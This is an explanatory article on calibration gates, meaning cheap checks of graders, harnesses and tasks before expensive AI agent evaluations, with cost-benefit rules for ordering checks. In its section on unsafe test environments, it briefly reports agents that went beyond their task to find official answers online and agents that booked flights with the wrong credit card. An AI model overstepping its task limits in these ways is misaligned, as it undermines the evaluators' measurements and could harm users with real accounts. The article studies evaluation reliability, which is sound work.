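# Calibration gates: cheap checks before expensive experiments on AI agents

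## What a calibration gate is and where the practice comes from

A calibration gate is a cheap test of a measuring instrument, run before an expensive experiment, with a rule set in advance for whether the experiment goes ahead. The experiments here are trials of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a web browser or a database. A trial can take thousands of runs and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a fault in the scoring software can make all of it worthless. The practice has no settled name, and researchers call it an instrument check, a substrate gate, a pilot or simply calibration.

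HAL, a public ranking of agents introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), shows what can go wrong. One of its benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, has an agent change flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on it under two scaffolds (a scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control logic that turns a model into an agent). One scaffold was specific to the benchmark, and the other, called Generalist, was HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower. A reader of the ranking would have concluded that general-purpose agents perform much worse than specialized ones.

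Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the scoring. TAU-bench scores a conversation only after it ends, which happens when the agent calls a terminating tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit, and the customer usually did not reply with the stop signal. The scoring code then never ran, and the software stored a zero. Scoring ran on 98% of the rival scaffold's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. Liu then applied the benchmark's own scoring rule to the unscored conversations, without running any agent. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which tied it with the rival scaffold.

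Most of that gain comes from tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that did nothing would also pass them. But on the tasks that did require a change, 23 of the unscored conversations contained the required change and had still been counted as failures.

The public archive holds 2,334 airline records. A few lines of code can expose the fault by counting how many conversations reached the scoring code and printing the fraction beside the score. Ten trial conversations would almost certainly have been enough to reveal it. If 49% of conversations go unscored, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would be scored is about one in 800.

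A **rollout** is one complete conversation, including all its model calls and tool uses. The **harness** is the software that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it and records what it does. The **grader** turns a rollout into a score. It can be a test suite, a script, a person or a language model (called an LLM judge). The tasks, harness and grader together make up the **instrument**. In this case, HAL's grading rule and Generalist's way of saying goodbye were each reasonable but caused a fault in combination, so it makes sense to test the instrument as a whole.

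A **calibration step** is a cheap test of whether the instrument gives the right reading on cases where researchers already know the answer, or whether it could detect the effect they are looking for. The **gate** is the rule that turns the result into a decision, such as "Start only if at least 19 of 20 trial rollouts per scaffold reach the grader." The **main run** is the large, expensive set of rollouts that answers the research question. A **pilot** is a small set of real rollouts made before the main run. A calibration step can be a pilot, but many useful checks need no new rollouts. Liu's audit, for example, required no agent runs or model calls. Researchers describe such checks as near-zero compute, meaning that they use negligible compute compared with the main run.

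### Three senses of "calibration"

The word is overloaded, and papers on agents use it in at least three ways.

One is the test of an instrument. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents should maintain a memory whose contents go out of date, describes such a test in a section headed "Instrument Calibration". Before trying any maintenance method, the researchers ran the agent with no maintenance and required the run to meet five conditions in each of two tiers of the experiment, including at least 12 distinct items in use and at least 30 encounters with stale items. Without enough stale encounters, a maintenance method would have had nothing to fix, and good and bad methods would have looked alike. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that plan scientific experiments, applies the same idea using known cases, requiring that an agent that does nothing receive 0 and that the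 reference solution receive 1.

Elsewhere, "calibration" means setting a parameter. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a method for stopping rollouts early when they seem likely to fail. The researchers set each cut-off using a "calibration split", a batch of finished rollouts, so that it would let at least a given share of the successful ones finish. The paper also calls these cut-offs gates, but they stop single rollouts and don't affect whether an experiment starts.

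Forecasters call a predictor calibrated when its stated confidence matches observed frequency. For example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence turn out to be correct. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which also predicts the outcome of a rollout before it finishes, reserves part of its data for "probability calibration" in this sense.

In "calibration gate", "calibration" means testing an instrument. In practice, testing is easily confused with tuning. If a team adjusts an LLM judge's instructions until the judge agrees with human scores on fifty rollouts, the team has tuned the judge. To test whether the judge works, the team needs human-scored rollouts that it didn't use for tuning.

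### Why agent experiments call for gates

A question-answering benchmark compares one string with one reference answer for each question, so a researcher who finds a mistake in the test can quickly rerun it. An agent takes dozens of steps per task, with at least one model call at each step, and some rollouts last for hours. On *RLE-Bench* (2026), where coding agents do the work of robot-learning engineers, runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 2.4 hours on the benchmark's weighted average, and 51 of them cost about $3,900 in API fees (what a provider charges for access to its model). A researcher who finds a mistake after runs like these has to budget for repeating them.

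Rollouts also vary at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Liu reports, from earlier work with Zhongyi Han on coding agents, that switching harnesses changed the outcome of as many tasks as rerunning the same configuration did. Only repeated runs can separate a real difference from noise of that size, but their cost discourages researchers from doing them. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that repair failed power-grid calculations, covered more models and scenarios instead of repeating any configuration and gave expense as the reason, though the whole study cost under $1,000.

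Errors can also look like results. A grader that skips a rollout leaves a zero, which looks like a failed task. Liu lists several ways this can happen in agent evaluation but not in simpler benchmarks. The agent's own behaviour can decide whether grading happens, several layers of software log the same model call, and some graders replay the correct actions through the same environment the agent used, leaving traces in the agent's record. Liu found the grader's actions mixed in with the agent's in 68% of the airline records, and none of these faults raised an error message.

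A second case from HAL involves another scaffold for TAU-bench, which shows the agent a few worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found that these examples included actual benchmark tasks, so they threw out the scaffold's results. They discovered this through automated analysis of the logs, after evaluations that had cost, in their words, "a significant amount to run". Before running the evaluations, they could have searched the examples for the wording of the tasks at no cost.

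The amount of money at stake varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median price of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. The upper end includes *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of harness design for agents that operate robots, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which tries to make test scenarios resemble real use. *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents build interactive simulations from video, falls in between.

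| Source | Scale | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | One pass of one model over 500 coding tasks (SWE-bench Verified), three models priced | $715 to $935 |
| *RestoreBench* | 1,932 rollouts | $978 |
| *Video2World* | Nine methods on 222 instances, 1,044 agent-hours | about $9,700 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 21,730 rollouts, nine models, nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |
| *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | 242 agent runs from HAL | about $46,000 |
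| *Toward Agentic Robotics* | Over 470,000 rollouts | over $120,000, plus 28,000 GPU-hours |
| *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* | All experiments in one paper | about $200,000 |

Liu found that HAL's cost column counts some model calls twice, and that the amount of double counting varies between runs. In the 133 runs that could be checked, the reported cost exceeded the true cost by 36.5%. Liu does not establish whether the $40,000 total has the same error. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* takes its figures from HAL's cost records, so its $800 and $46,000 may also be too high.

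In another respect, published costs understate the total spent, because they tend to leave out failed attempts. The $200,000 in the last row excludes precursor experiments that the paper does not report and, for one of its two methods, development runs and runs that were later replaced. Money wasted because of a broken instrument would usually fall into those omitted categories.

### From de-risking to gates

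Machine-learning researchers have long advised one another to find out cheaply whether part of a project can work before building on it. They call this de-risking. Jacob Steinhardt's 2018 essay on research as a stochastic decision process gave the idea a general form, and Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, gave it a practical one in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, published in February 2024. (Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend.)

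Perez lists the steps of his workflow in order and tells readers to skip one only for a very strong reason. The researcher first sends 10 to 100 messages to a model in an ordinary chat window, then adds one to ten hand-made examples to the prompt, and then adds as many labelled examples as will fit. The next step is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. The researcher fine-tunes the model on examples only after these steps, and uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, as the last resort.

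The best-of-N step is the closest thing on the list to a calibration step. A reward function is a grader used in training, and a faulty one ruins the training run. Best-of-N shows what highly rated answers look like, so if they look bad, the researcher learns that the reward function is wrong before starting reinforcement learning.

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a follow-up by Hughes and Perez from early 2025, divides projects into two modes. In "de-risk mode", a researcher answers the most pressing questions in a notebook, with little documentation and no code review. About 50 lines of code were enough to de-risk one well-known study of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). "Extended project mode" adds tests, code review and version control, and it suits experiments with heavy compute, where a bug means an expensive rerun. Perez does about 75%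 of his work in de-risk mode. MAIA, an alignment group at MIT, now recommends Steinhardt's essay and a piece by Perez as reading in its course.

In an interview, Perez described running a quick experiment first and thinking through the motivation during or after it. He said this style is worthwhile when experiments are quick to run and highly informative. A commenter on the transcript objected that it selects for whatever is quick and easy, and so for projects that someone else would have done anyway. The objection is about choosing projects, but a milder version applies to gates, since a team may check what is easy to check and miss the fault that matters.

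That condition distinguishes a gate from de-risking. In de-risking, researchers test whether an idea works, usually by looking for early signs of the effect, and then decide informally what to do next. They use a gate when the main run can't be shortened to an afternoon. They test whether the instrument can be trusted, and they must act on the result according to a rule they set beforehand. The check is often outcome-neutral, meaning that it examines the quality of the measurement without looking at the effect under study. One example is checking the share of rollouts that reach the grader.

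Medicine has an older and more formal counterpart to the calibration gate. Before a large clinical trial, researchers may run a small pilot to see whether they can recruit patients and keep them in the study. They use progression criteria to decide whether the large trial can proceed.

By the second half of 2026, papers on agents included full calibration gates. *ERRAND* set numerical thresholds and tested them before the competing methods ran. *Autonomous Science Bench* has a rule against shortcuts in addition to its do-nothing and reference checks. The rule requires any predictor that ranks candidates without taking any measurements to fail the part of the benchmark that tests learning. In a neighbouring field, Singh's *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) published gate outputs along with the code of a reproduction study.

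Examples like these show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Liu cites a proposal called *Rollout Cards*, which audited 50 research repositories and found that none reported failed or skipped runs. If that is typical, most teams do not publish even the simplest number a gate could use. Liu also expects silent instrument errors to be widespread, but says this is based on how evaluation software works, not on a survey.

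### What a gate can catch

The most familiar use of a calibration gate is to catch a faulty grader. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, the reference solution scored 0.706 instead of 1.000 because the grader required a declaration that no permitted method could make. Checking that one known case was enough to reveal the fault. Graders can also fail for one method and not another, which is worse for a comparison. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in models that read images, one trained model's accuracy appeared to collapse to 6.9% on a set of questions because the scoring program did not recognise how the model phrased its answers. Reading about 340 answers by hand exposed the bug.

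The harness can be faulty even when the grader works correctly. During the experiments for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a default setting turned off the model's reasoning. Four GPUs ran for four hours producing data for the wrong condition, which was saved under the intended condition's filename. The team noticed because it had rerun a known baseline the same day and got 1.1% on a measure where the earlier result was 24%.

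Singh reproduced a world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings respond to actions. A low-resolution test image, almost indistinguishable by eye from the real environment, spoiled the planning results of three paid training runs. Throughout, a check on whether the model tracked its own position gave a nearly perfect reading. This is an example of a false pass, in which a check lets a faulty instrument through. A false stop is the opposite mistake of rejecting a sound instrument.

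An instrument can also lack headroom, meaning room for scores to move. If every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds, two methods will tie even if one is better. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of dependent software calls, has two groups of tasks that no model passes, although a reference solution does. The paper does not settle whether these tasks are very hard or the benchmark has a defect, and it warns that researchers should find the cause of all-zero scores before interpreting them.

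An experiment can also be wasted when everything works but the sample is too small to give a clear answer. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Singh's corrected model reached 47 of 50 goals, against 42 of 50 for the original model on the same episodes. The test of this ten-percentage-point difference gave p = 0.0625, and Singh rightly treats the difference as not established. Liu's per-model comparisons use as few as 40 records each, which is also too few to detect differences of a few points. A team can work out before the main run whether its planned sample could detect the difference it cares about.

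Finally, the test environment may be unsafe. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. The airline was simulated, so no one was charged, but the same tool would charge a real card if it were connected to a live booking system. Their agents also went beyond the task in eight cases on a web-research benchmark, where they found the official answer online. So before any agent runs, even in a pilot, someone has to establish which sites it can reach and whether its tools touch real accounts.

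## Deciding whether a gate is worth its cost and which check comes first

Each test for the faults described above takes time, and some need rollouts of their own, so a team has to decide which tests are worth running and which to run first. The reasoning comes from the more general problem of planning a project that may turn out to be impossible.

### Informative work first

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends that when every part of a project must succeed, researchers order the parts by how much information they yield per unit of time. Parts that are likely to fail move earlier, and so do quick ones. Steinhardt used to start with the easy parts, but he often hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including the finished work. Starting with the hardest part isn't right either, because a part may be hard only in the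 sense of being long. A tricky calculation that will take days but almost certainly work can wait until after a short task that the researcher has never tried.

He gives two ways to measure this and applies both to the same two tasks. The easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while the hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

One measure is the expected time saved. If the easy task comes first and fails, the researcher can skip the hard one. This happens 10% of the time and saves 240 minutes, for an average of 24 minutes. If the hard task comes first, it fails 60% of the time, but skipping the easy task saves only 30 minutes, for an average of 18. The easy task should therefore go first, though the difference is only 6 minutes. If the hard task took 2 hours instead of 4, it should go first.

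The other measure is the failure rate. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work. A task of length T then succeeds with probability p = e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate, so λ = ln(1/p)/T. λ is about 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so by this measure the hard task should go first instead.

The two measures give different results because they rest on different assumptions about when the researcher learns of a failure. Expected time saved is calculated as if the researcher learns of it only at the end, so a failed hard task always takes its full four hours. The failure rate is based on the assumption that the researcher can learn of it at any time, and a task with a 60% chance of failing will often fail early. The hard task then takes about 157 minutes on average, so trying it first takes less time. The choice hardly matters in this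 example, because the wrong order adds 6 minutes on average under one assumption and less than 2 under the other.

For experiments on agents, the better assumption depends on the fault. A harness that crashes does so in plain view, usually within minutes. A silent scoring error like the one in HAL's airline results can stay hidden until someone analyses the finished data, or for longer. Anyone planning a main run should assume that a silent fault will use up the whole budget before it comes to light. For tasks in between, Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* has a practical suggestion, which is to estimate how long it would take to discover a blocker instead of how long it would take to finish. (The post's author has since disowned it as career advice, but for reasons that don't affect this tip.)

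Steinhardt finds it more effective to de-risk every task before completing any of them, a pattern he summarizes as "De-risk all components (to the extent feasible), then execute." For example, if a project requires training a model on a large dataset that is laborious to download and convert, the researcher can first download a few thousand examples, read several by hand and compute some summary statistics. A calibration gate applies this pattern to a measuring instrument.

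The evidence for the approach is one researcher's experience. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year, then finished a project every four months on average after changing his methods, though he credits other changes too. He also admits that his probabilities are made up and that in practice he sorts tasks into rough buckets. A more serious problem is that a failed experiment rarely rules out an idea, because, as Steinhardt warns, one attempt covers only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. This is less of a problem for calibration checks, because a question such as whether a grader gives full marks to a correct solution has a definite answer.

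### A rule for a single gate

The same reasoning gives a rule for deciding whether a gate is worth its cost. Suppose the main run costs C and the instrument is faulty with probability q, in which case the results are worthless and the team wastes C. The gate costs g. It detects a faulty instrument with probability s and wrongly stops a sound one with probability f. Each false stop causes a loss L, which covers the time the team spends looking for a nonexistent fault and any damage from the delay.

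The gate saves C when the instrument is faulty and the gate detects it, which has probability q·s. It costs the team L when the instrument is sound and the gate halts it anyway, which has probability (1−q)·f. The team pays g in every case. On average, then, the gate pays when

g < q·s·C − (1−q)·f·L

In an invented example, the main run costs $40,000, about what HAL's evaluations cost, and the gate costs $200. The team estimates a 20% chance of a serious fault. The gate would detect 70% of such faults and halt 5% of sound instruments, and each false stop would cost $5,000.

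| What happens | Probability | Gain or loss from having the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrument, gate stops it | 14% | +$39,800 |
| Faulty instrument, gate passes it | 6% | −$200 |
| Sound instrument, gate passes it | 76% | −$200 |
| Sound instrument, gate stops it | 4% | −$5,200 |

The average gain is $5,200, or 26 times the cost of the gate. But in 86% of cases the gate leaves the team slightly or considerably worse off. A team that judged gates by its last three or four projects could easily conclude that they are a waste of time.

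The hardest number to estimate is q, because a team has little to go on except its own record of runs that it had to repeat. Fortunately, a rough guess is often enough. Solving the inequality for q gives a break-even point of

q = (g + f·L) / (s·C + f·L)

which is about 1.6% in the example. The team doesn't need to know whether the chance of a fault is 10% or 30%. It only needs to be confident that the chance is above one in sixty.

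The rule assumes that a faulty main run is worth nothing, but some faults leave the data intact. In the airline case, for example, Liu could rescore the stored conversations. If rescoring could save 90% of the value of a $40,000 run, only $4,000 would be at stake, and the gain from the gate would shrink to $160. Rescoring won't help if a default setting has turned off the model's reasoning, because the rollouts themselves are wrong. Checks on settings and on the harness therefore protect more money than checks on a grader that can be rerun later.

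A faulty run can also do harm if nobody notices the fault, because the team publishes a false result and other people act on it. The rule leaves out this harm, so it understates the value of gates that catch silent errors.

### When a gate stops paying

A cheap main run is the most common reason to skip a gate. With the other numbers unchanged, the gate in the example breaks even when the main run costs about $2,900. For a study the size of *RestoreBench*, which cost $978 in all, the gate would lose about $260 on average. A team in that position should start the main run and look at the first results as they arrive.

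The check may also detect too few faults to be worth running. This is rarely a problem on an expensive run, because with a 20% chance of a fault and $40,000 at stake, even a check that detects one fault in twenty breaks even. It matters more when faults are unlikely. If the chance of a fault is 5%, the check has to detect at least 22% of faults to break even. Repeating a check that the instrument has already passed detects almost no faults if nothing has changed since.

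Delay can cost more than the API bill. The API bill for a gate may be $200, but if a researcher spends three days building it, the gate's cost, g, should include those days. At $1,000 a day, g rises to $3,200 and the average gain falls from $5,200 to $2,200. False stops can also be expensive, for example if the team loses its reserved time on a computing cluster. With g at $200 and a 5% false-stop rate, the gate breaks even when L, the cost of a false stop, is $135,000. If the gate halted 30% of sound instruments, it would break even at $22,500.

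False stops also become a larger share of all stops as faults become rarer. Suppose a team has used the same instrument for months and puts the chance of a fault at 1%. The gate would then detect a real fault in 0.7% of projects and halt a sound instrument in about 5%, so seven of every eight stops would be false. The team would lose about $170 per project by using the gate.

### The value of information

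Decision theorists have a general version of this calculation. The expected value of sample information is how much new data would increase the expected payoff of a person's best decision, averaged over everything the data might show. Collecting the data is worthwhile if this increase exceeds the cost of doing so. Health economists use this reasoning to plan clinical trials. *Supporting Looked After Children and Care Leavers In Decreasing Drugs, and alcohol*, the protocol for a pilot trial with young people in care, defines the expected net gain of further research as the value of the sample information minus the total cost of the research.

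The rule for gates has the same form. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of the information, and g is its cost. The rule treats starting the main run unchecked as "the best decision without the data", but a team could also skip the gate and investigate the instrument thoroughly every time.

In the invented example, starting the main run unchecked wastes $8,000 on average (20% of $40,000). Suppose that a thorough investigation finds every fault and costs $5,000 when there is nothing to find. The cost of tracing a real fault doesn't affect the comparison, because the team will have to pay it eventually. Investigating every time wastes $4,000 on average. Using the gate wastes $2,800, including the gate's own cost and the faults it misses. The gate therefore saves $5,200 compared with running unchecked, but only $1,200 compared with always investigating, the best plan without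 a gate. If the main run cost much more than $40,000, or if the instrument were brand new, the thorough investigation would be the better choice.

A simpler calculation can rule out some gates. *Expected Value of Sample Information*, a guide to designing trials that analyse their data at planned intervals, first compares the cost of research with the value of perfect information. A perfect check, which would detect every fault and never halt a sound instrument, would be worth q·C more than running unchecked, or $8,000 in the example. A real check that costs more than this isn't worth running, and the team can find that out without estimating s, f or L.

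Apart from its cost, information that a person is free to ignore can never have negative value. A gate can, because the team commits to obeying it. If a failed check is probably a false alarm and stopping by mistake is expensive, the team loses money by obeying the gate. How strict the gate should be therefore depends on the costs of wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing.

Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials*, treated a medical pilot trial and the large trial after it as a single programme and searched for the design with the highest expected utility. Their example was a programme to help adults with learning disabilities manage type 2 diabetes. The best pilot had 41 patients in each group and a very lenient test, which would pass an ineffective treatment 39% of the time in order to keep the chance of rejecting an effective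 one down to 11%. It was still better than a pilot with no test of effectiveness, which amounts to a gate that passes everything. The advantage was equivalent to needing 66 fewer participants.

Their numbers depend on hypothetical preferences, and their pilot tests the treatment effect, which an outcome-neutral check would not do. The result also doesn't justify lenient calibration gates. If an ineffective treatment passes the pilot, the large trial will probably still reject it. A main run has no such safeguard against a broken grader, because the grader produces the scores. In the invented example, missing a fault costs $40,000 and a false stop costs $5,000, so the gate should be fairly strict.

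### Ordering several checks

Most teams will have several checks to choose from. Steinhardt gave up on expected time saved for longer lists because K tasks can be done in K! orders, which quickly become too many to compare. If the tasks are independent, though, there is no need to compare every order. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews research on testing a system whose parts must all work. The best plan is to divide the cost of each test by the probability that the part fails and start with the lowest ratio. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), three researchers found this rule independently in the 1960s.

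The proof compares two neighbouring tests, A and B, which cost a and b and fail with probabilities x and y. Running A first has an expected cost of a + (1−x)b, because the team pays for B only if A passes. Running B first has an expected cost of b + (1−y)a. The first sum is smaller exactly when a/x is smaller than b/y. Any order that doesn't run from the lowest ratio of cost to failure probability to the highest therefore has two neighbours that the team could swap to save money.

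Steinhardt's two measures both divide a task's average duration by its probability of failure, but they use different durations. If failures appear only at the end, the ratio is 30/0.1 = 300 for the easy task and 240/0.6 = 400 for the hard task. If failures can appear at any time, the average durations fall to about 28 and 157 minutes, and the ratios become 285 and 262.

The rule can be applied to a set of calibration checks by using each check's chance of stopping the project. The figures here are again invented.

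| Check | Cost | Chance of a stop | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore old transcripts with the current grader | $10 | 6% | $167 |
| Score a reference solution and an agent that does nothing | $20 | 8% | $250 |
| Run a pilot of 20 rollouts | $300 | 15% | $2,000 |
| Have people score 100 old rollouts to test an LLM judge | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |

In this order, the checks cost about $656 on average, because stopping at an early check avoids the cost of the later ones. The reverse order costs about $792. The difference of about $136 is small compared with a $40,000 main run, so a team that can't agree on the order should pick one and start.

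The two cheapest checks in the table together cost a tenth as much as the pilot, and running them first may save the team from paying for pilot rollouts that a broken grader would score. Miranda (2026), who teaches a research course at Stanford, tells students to find the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first, a technique that Michael Bernstein calls vectoring. This advice leaves out cost. It would put the pilot first because the pilot has the highest chance of a stop, which would be sensible if the checks cost about the same.

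Unlike the checks in the theory, some real checks have to wait for others. If a team has no old rollouts, for instance, the pilot must come before the human scoring because it supplies the rollouts to score. Checks may also overlap, in which case the simple ratio no longer guarantees the best order. Ünlüyurt reports that the general problem with dependent tests is NP-complete, meaning no one knows an efficient way to solve it exactly. A team with four checks can still compare all 24 orders in a spreadsheet.

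Repairs are a bigger departure from the theory, which assumes that one failure decides the outcome. A team with a broken grader will usually fix it and carry on. It will then want to repeat the earlier checks, since the fix may have broken something else, and this is another reason to put cheap checks first. It is also a reason to run the very cheap checks together, even after one has failed, so that the team can repair several faults at once.

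Each check that passes also makes the next one less valuable. In the example with the $200 gate, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 7%. A second gate with the same cost and error rates would then gain about $1,600, a third about $240, and a fourth would lose about $230. These figures assume that the gates miss faults independently. If a second gate misses the same faults as the first, it is worth nothing. In the HAL case, for example, old transcripts from the benchmark's own scaffold would have looked fine, since 98% of those conversations reached the scoring code. Only a trial with the Generalist scaffold could show that its way of ending a conversation was a problem. A pilot that costs thirty times as much as rescoring may still be the better second check, because it can detect different faults.

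### Gates and cheaper rollouts

Another way to limit the loss from a bad experiment is to shorten its rollouts. EarlyEval, which Shi and colleagues built to predict outcomes, stops a rollout once its result seems clear. In one 45-step coding run, the agent fixed the bug at step 23 with its only change to the source code, and the remaining steps did not affect the score.

EarlyEval trains two small decision-tree models on finished rollouts by other agents on the same benchmark, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step of a new rollout, the models estimate the probabilities of success and failure from features such as how often the agent has edited files, repeated itself or met an error. If either probability crosses a preset threshold, the system halts the rollout and records the predicted result. Shi and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with more than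 21,000 rollouts, each time on an agent that wasn't in the models' training data. At the recommended settings, it cut 13% to 26% of steps, and its predictions were right for 89% to 97% of the rollouts it halted. The agents' measured success rates shifted by one to two percentage points on average.

If cost were proportional to the number of steps, early stopping would save $5,200 to $10,400 on a $40,000 main run. This is at least as much as the gate in the invented example gains on average, and the team saves it whether or not the instrument is faulty. For a team that tests new versions of an agent every week on an established benchmark, early stopping may well be the better investment.

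EarlyEval doesn't do the job of a gate, however. It needs finished and scored rollouts, so it can't help with the first experiment on a new benchmark, where faults are most likely. It also learns from the grader's scores, so it could reproduce the grader's errors. If the grader recorded a zero whenever an agent said goodbye in the wrong way, the models could learn to predict that zero.

Early stopping shifts measured success rates by two points on average, which is tolerable when a team is choosing a prompt but could hide or create a difference of similar size between two methods. The shift is larger for some agents. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, early stopping lowered one agent's measured success rate by 4.6 points. The early-stopping models also performed worse on unfamiliar scaffolds than on unfamiliar language models, which is a drawback for studies that compare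 scaffolds. Shi and colleagues recommend full rollouts for any score a team plans to publish.

A team can use both a gate and early stopping, since they save money in different ways. If early stopping cut the cost of the $40,000 run by 26%, less money would be at risk, and the average gain from the gate would fall from $5,200 to about $3,700. The gate would still save many times what it costs, and it should come before the team trains any predictor on the grader's scores.

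## Checking the grader and the tasks before any agent runs

A grader will score anything in the right format, whether or not an agent produced it. A researcher can therefore test it on hand-written solutions, deliberately bad answers and transcripts from earlier work. These tests need no new rollouts, and most of the work is usually in preparing the cases.

### Answers with a known score

An obvious first check is to give the grader some answers that should pass and some that should fail. Choosing them takes thought, because the grader's developer has most likely already tried a perfect answer and a blank one.

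SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, shows what those two cases can miss. Each task gives the agent a problem report from an open-source Python project and asks for a fix. The grader runs some tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is solved, and others that check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The untouched code therefore fails by design, and the human developers' fix passes.

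OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the task description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One of these tasks describes a single bug in a mathematical function but tests for three.

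OpenAI picked tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the 500, even if all the others are perfect. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for much of what models still got wrong.

Careful reading hadn't been enough to prevent this. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to weed out these flaws. A better way to check whether a grader is too narrow is to run it on a second solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first. If that solution fails, either it is wrong or the tests are too strict, and an engineer can usually tell which.

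The known failures used to test a grader should be near misses. A report can contain the right figure but attach it to the wrong period or unit, and a test case with a wildly wrong figure would not reveal that the grader ignores periods and units. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, examined 60 synthetic financial records and found five that passed a check on the numbers but did not meet the full reporting requirements.

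Even with a sound grader, a task can be a poor test if its answer was in the model's training data. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to probe three other models about each task over 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. A researcher can run a similar check in a chat window before paying for any rollouts. If the model reproduces the fix, the task is no longer a fair test of that model, but the fix may have been in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it.

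### Doing nothing, and doing everything right

A no-op agent starts the task, does nothing and stops. A reference solution is a complete correct answer prepared in advance. Neither needs a language model, so a team can run both on every task at almost no cost. They are most useful when run through the whole evaluation setup, because they then also test whether the harness starts the task properly and puts the result where the grader reads it.

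The no-op agent should normally score 0 and the reference solution should get full marks. The reference solution's score of 0.706 on DMAIC-Bench revealed a faulty grader. A no-op score above 0 may also indicate a fault, but some tasks require no action, such as the TAU-bench requests where the database should stay unchanged. A team can drop such tasks or report the no-op score beside the agents' scores. If the no-op agent scores 20%, an agent that scores 25% is only 5 points better than doing nothing.

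Checking the scores task by task is important. If a reference solution averages 97% over 100 pass-or-fail tasks, three tasks are broken, and they will look like very hard tasks in the results of the main run.

The reference solution should also work under the same restrictions as the agent. In *Autonomous Science Bench*, each reference solution uses the same commands and public data that agents get. A reference solution that read the answer from a hidden file would still test whether the grader accepts a correct answer, but the task might be impossible for an agent.

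Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement. In SWE-bench Verified, the developers' fix passes the tests and the untouched code fails them, but at least 82 of the tasks are still flawed.

### Strategies that ought to fail

A harder test of the grader and tasks is to try a simple strategy that does something but doesn't use the skill the experiment is supposed to measure. If the strategy passes, an agent without that skill can pass too.

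*Autonomous Science Bench* has an unusually thorough version of this check. Its six campaigns are based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. The agent orders batches of experiments from a simulated laboratory and uses the results of each batch to choose the next. At the end, it submits a model that predicts the results of experiments it was not allowed to order. It succeeds only if it has found enough good designs (the discovery test) and its model ranks the unseen designs well enough (the learning test). The paper calls these tests gates, though they only grade agents.

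The learning test uses a ranking score called NDCG. A design's relevance is how far its true value exceeds a baseline, or zero if it falls short. The design that the model ranks in place i contributes its relevance divided by log₂(i+1), so good designs count for more near the top. The score is the total for the top k places divided by the total for a perfect ranking, so it falls between 0 and 1.

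To set the pass marks, the developers simulated many strategies on the recorded data. Some chose experiments at random, spread them evenly over the possibilities or followed a fixed rule from the scientific literature. Others ordered nothing and ranked the unseen designs using only the data that every agent receives at the start. The developers also simulated standard optimization methods, which do learn from results. They then required each campaign to meet four criteria:

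1. The reference solution passes both tests on the released version of the data, with a margin of at least 10%.
2. Strategies that ignore their results, and predictors that order no experiments, fail on at least 90% of the alternative versions of the data.
3. The discovery test asks for no more than half of the good designs available.
4. The set of unseen designs contains at least k relevant ones, where k is the number of top places that the ranking score covers.

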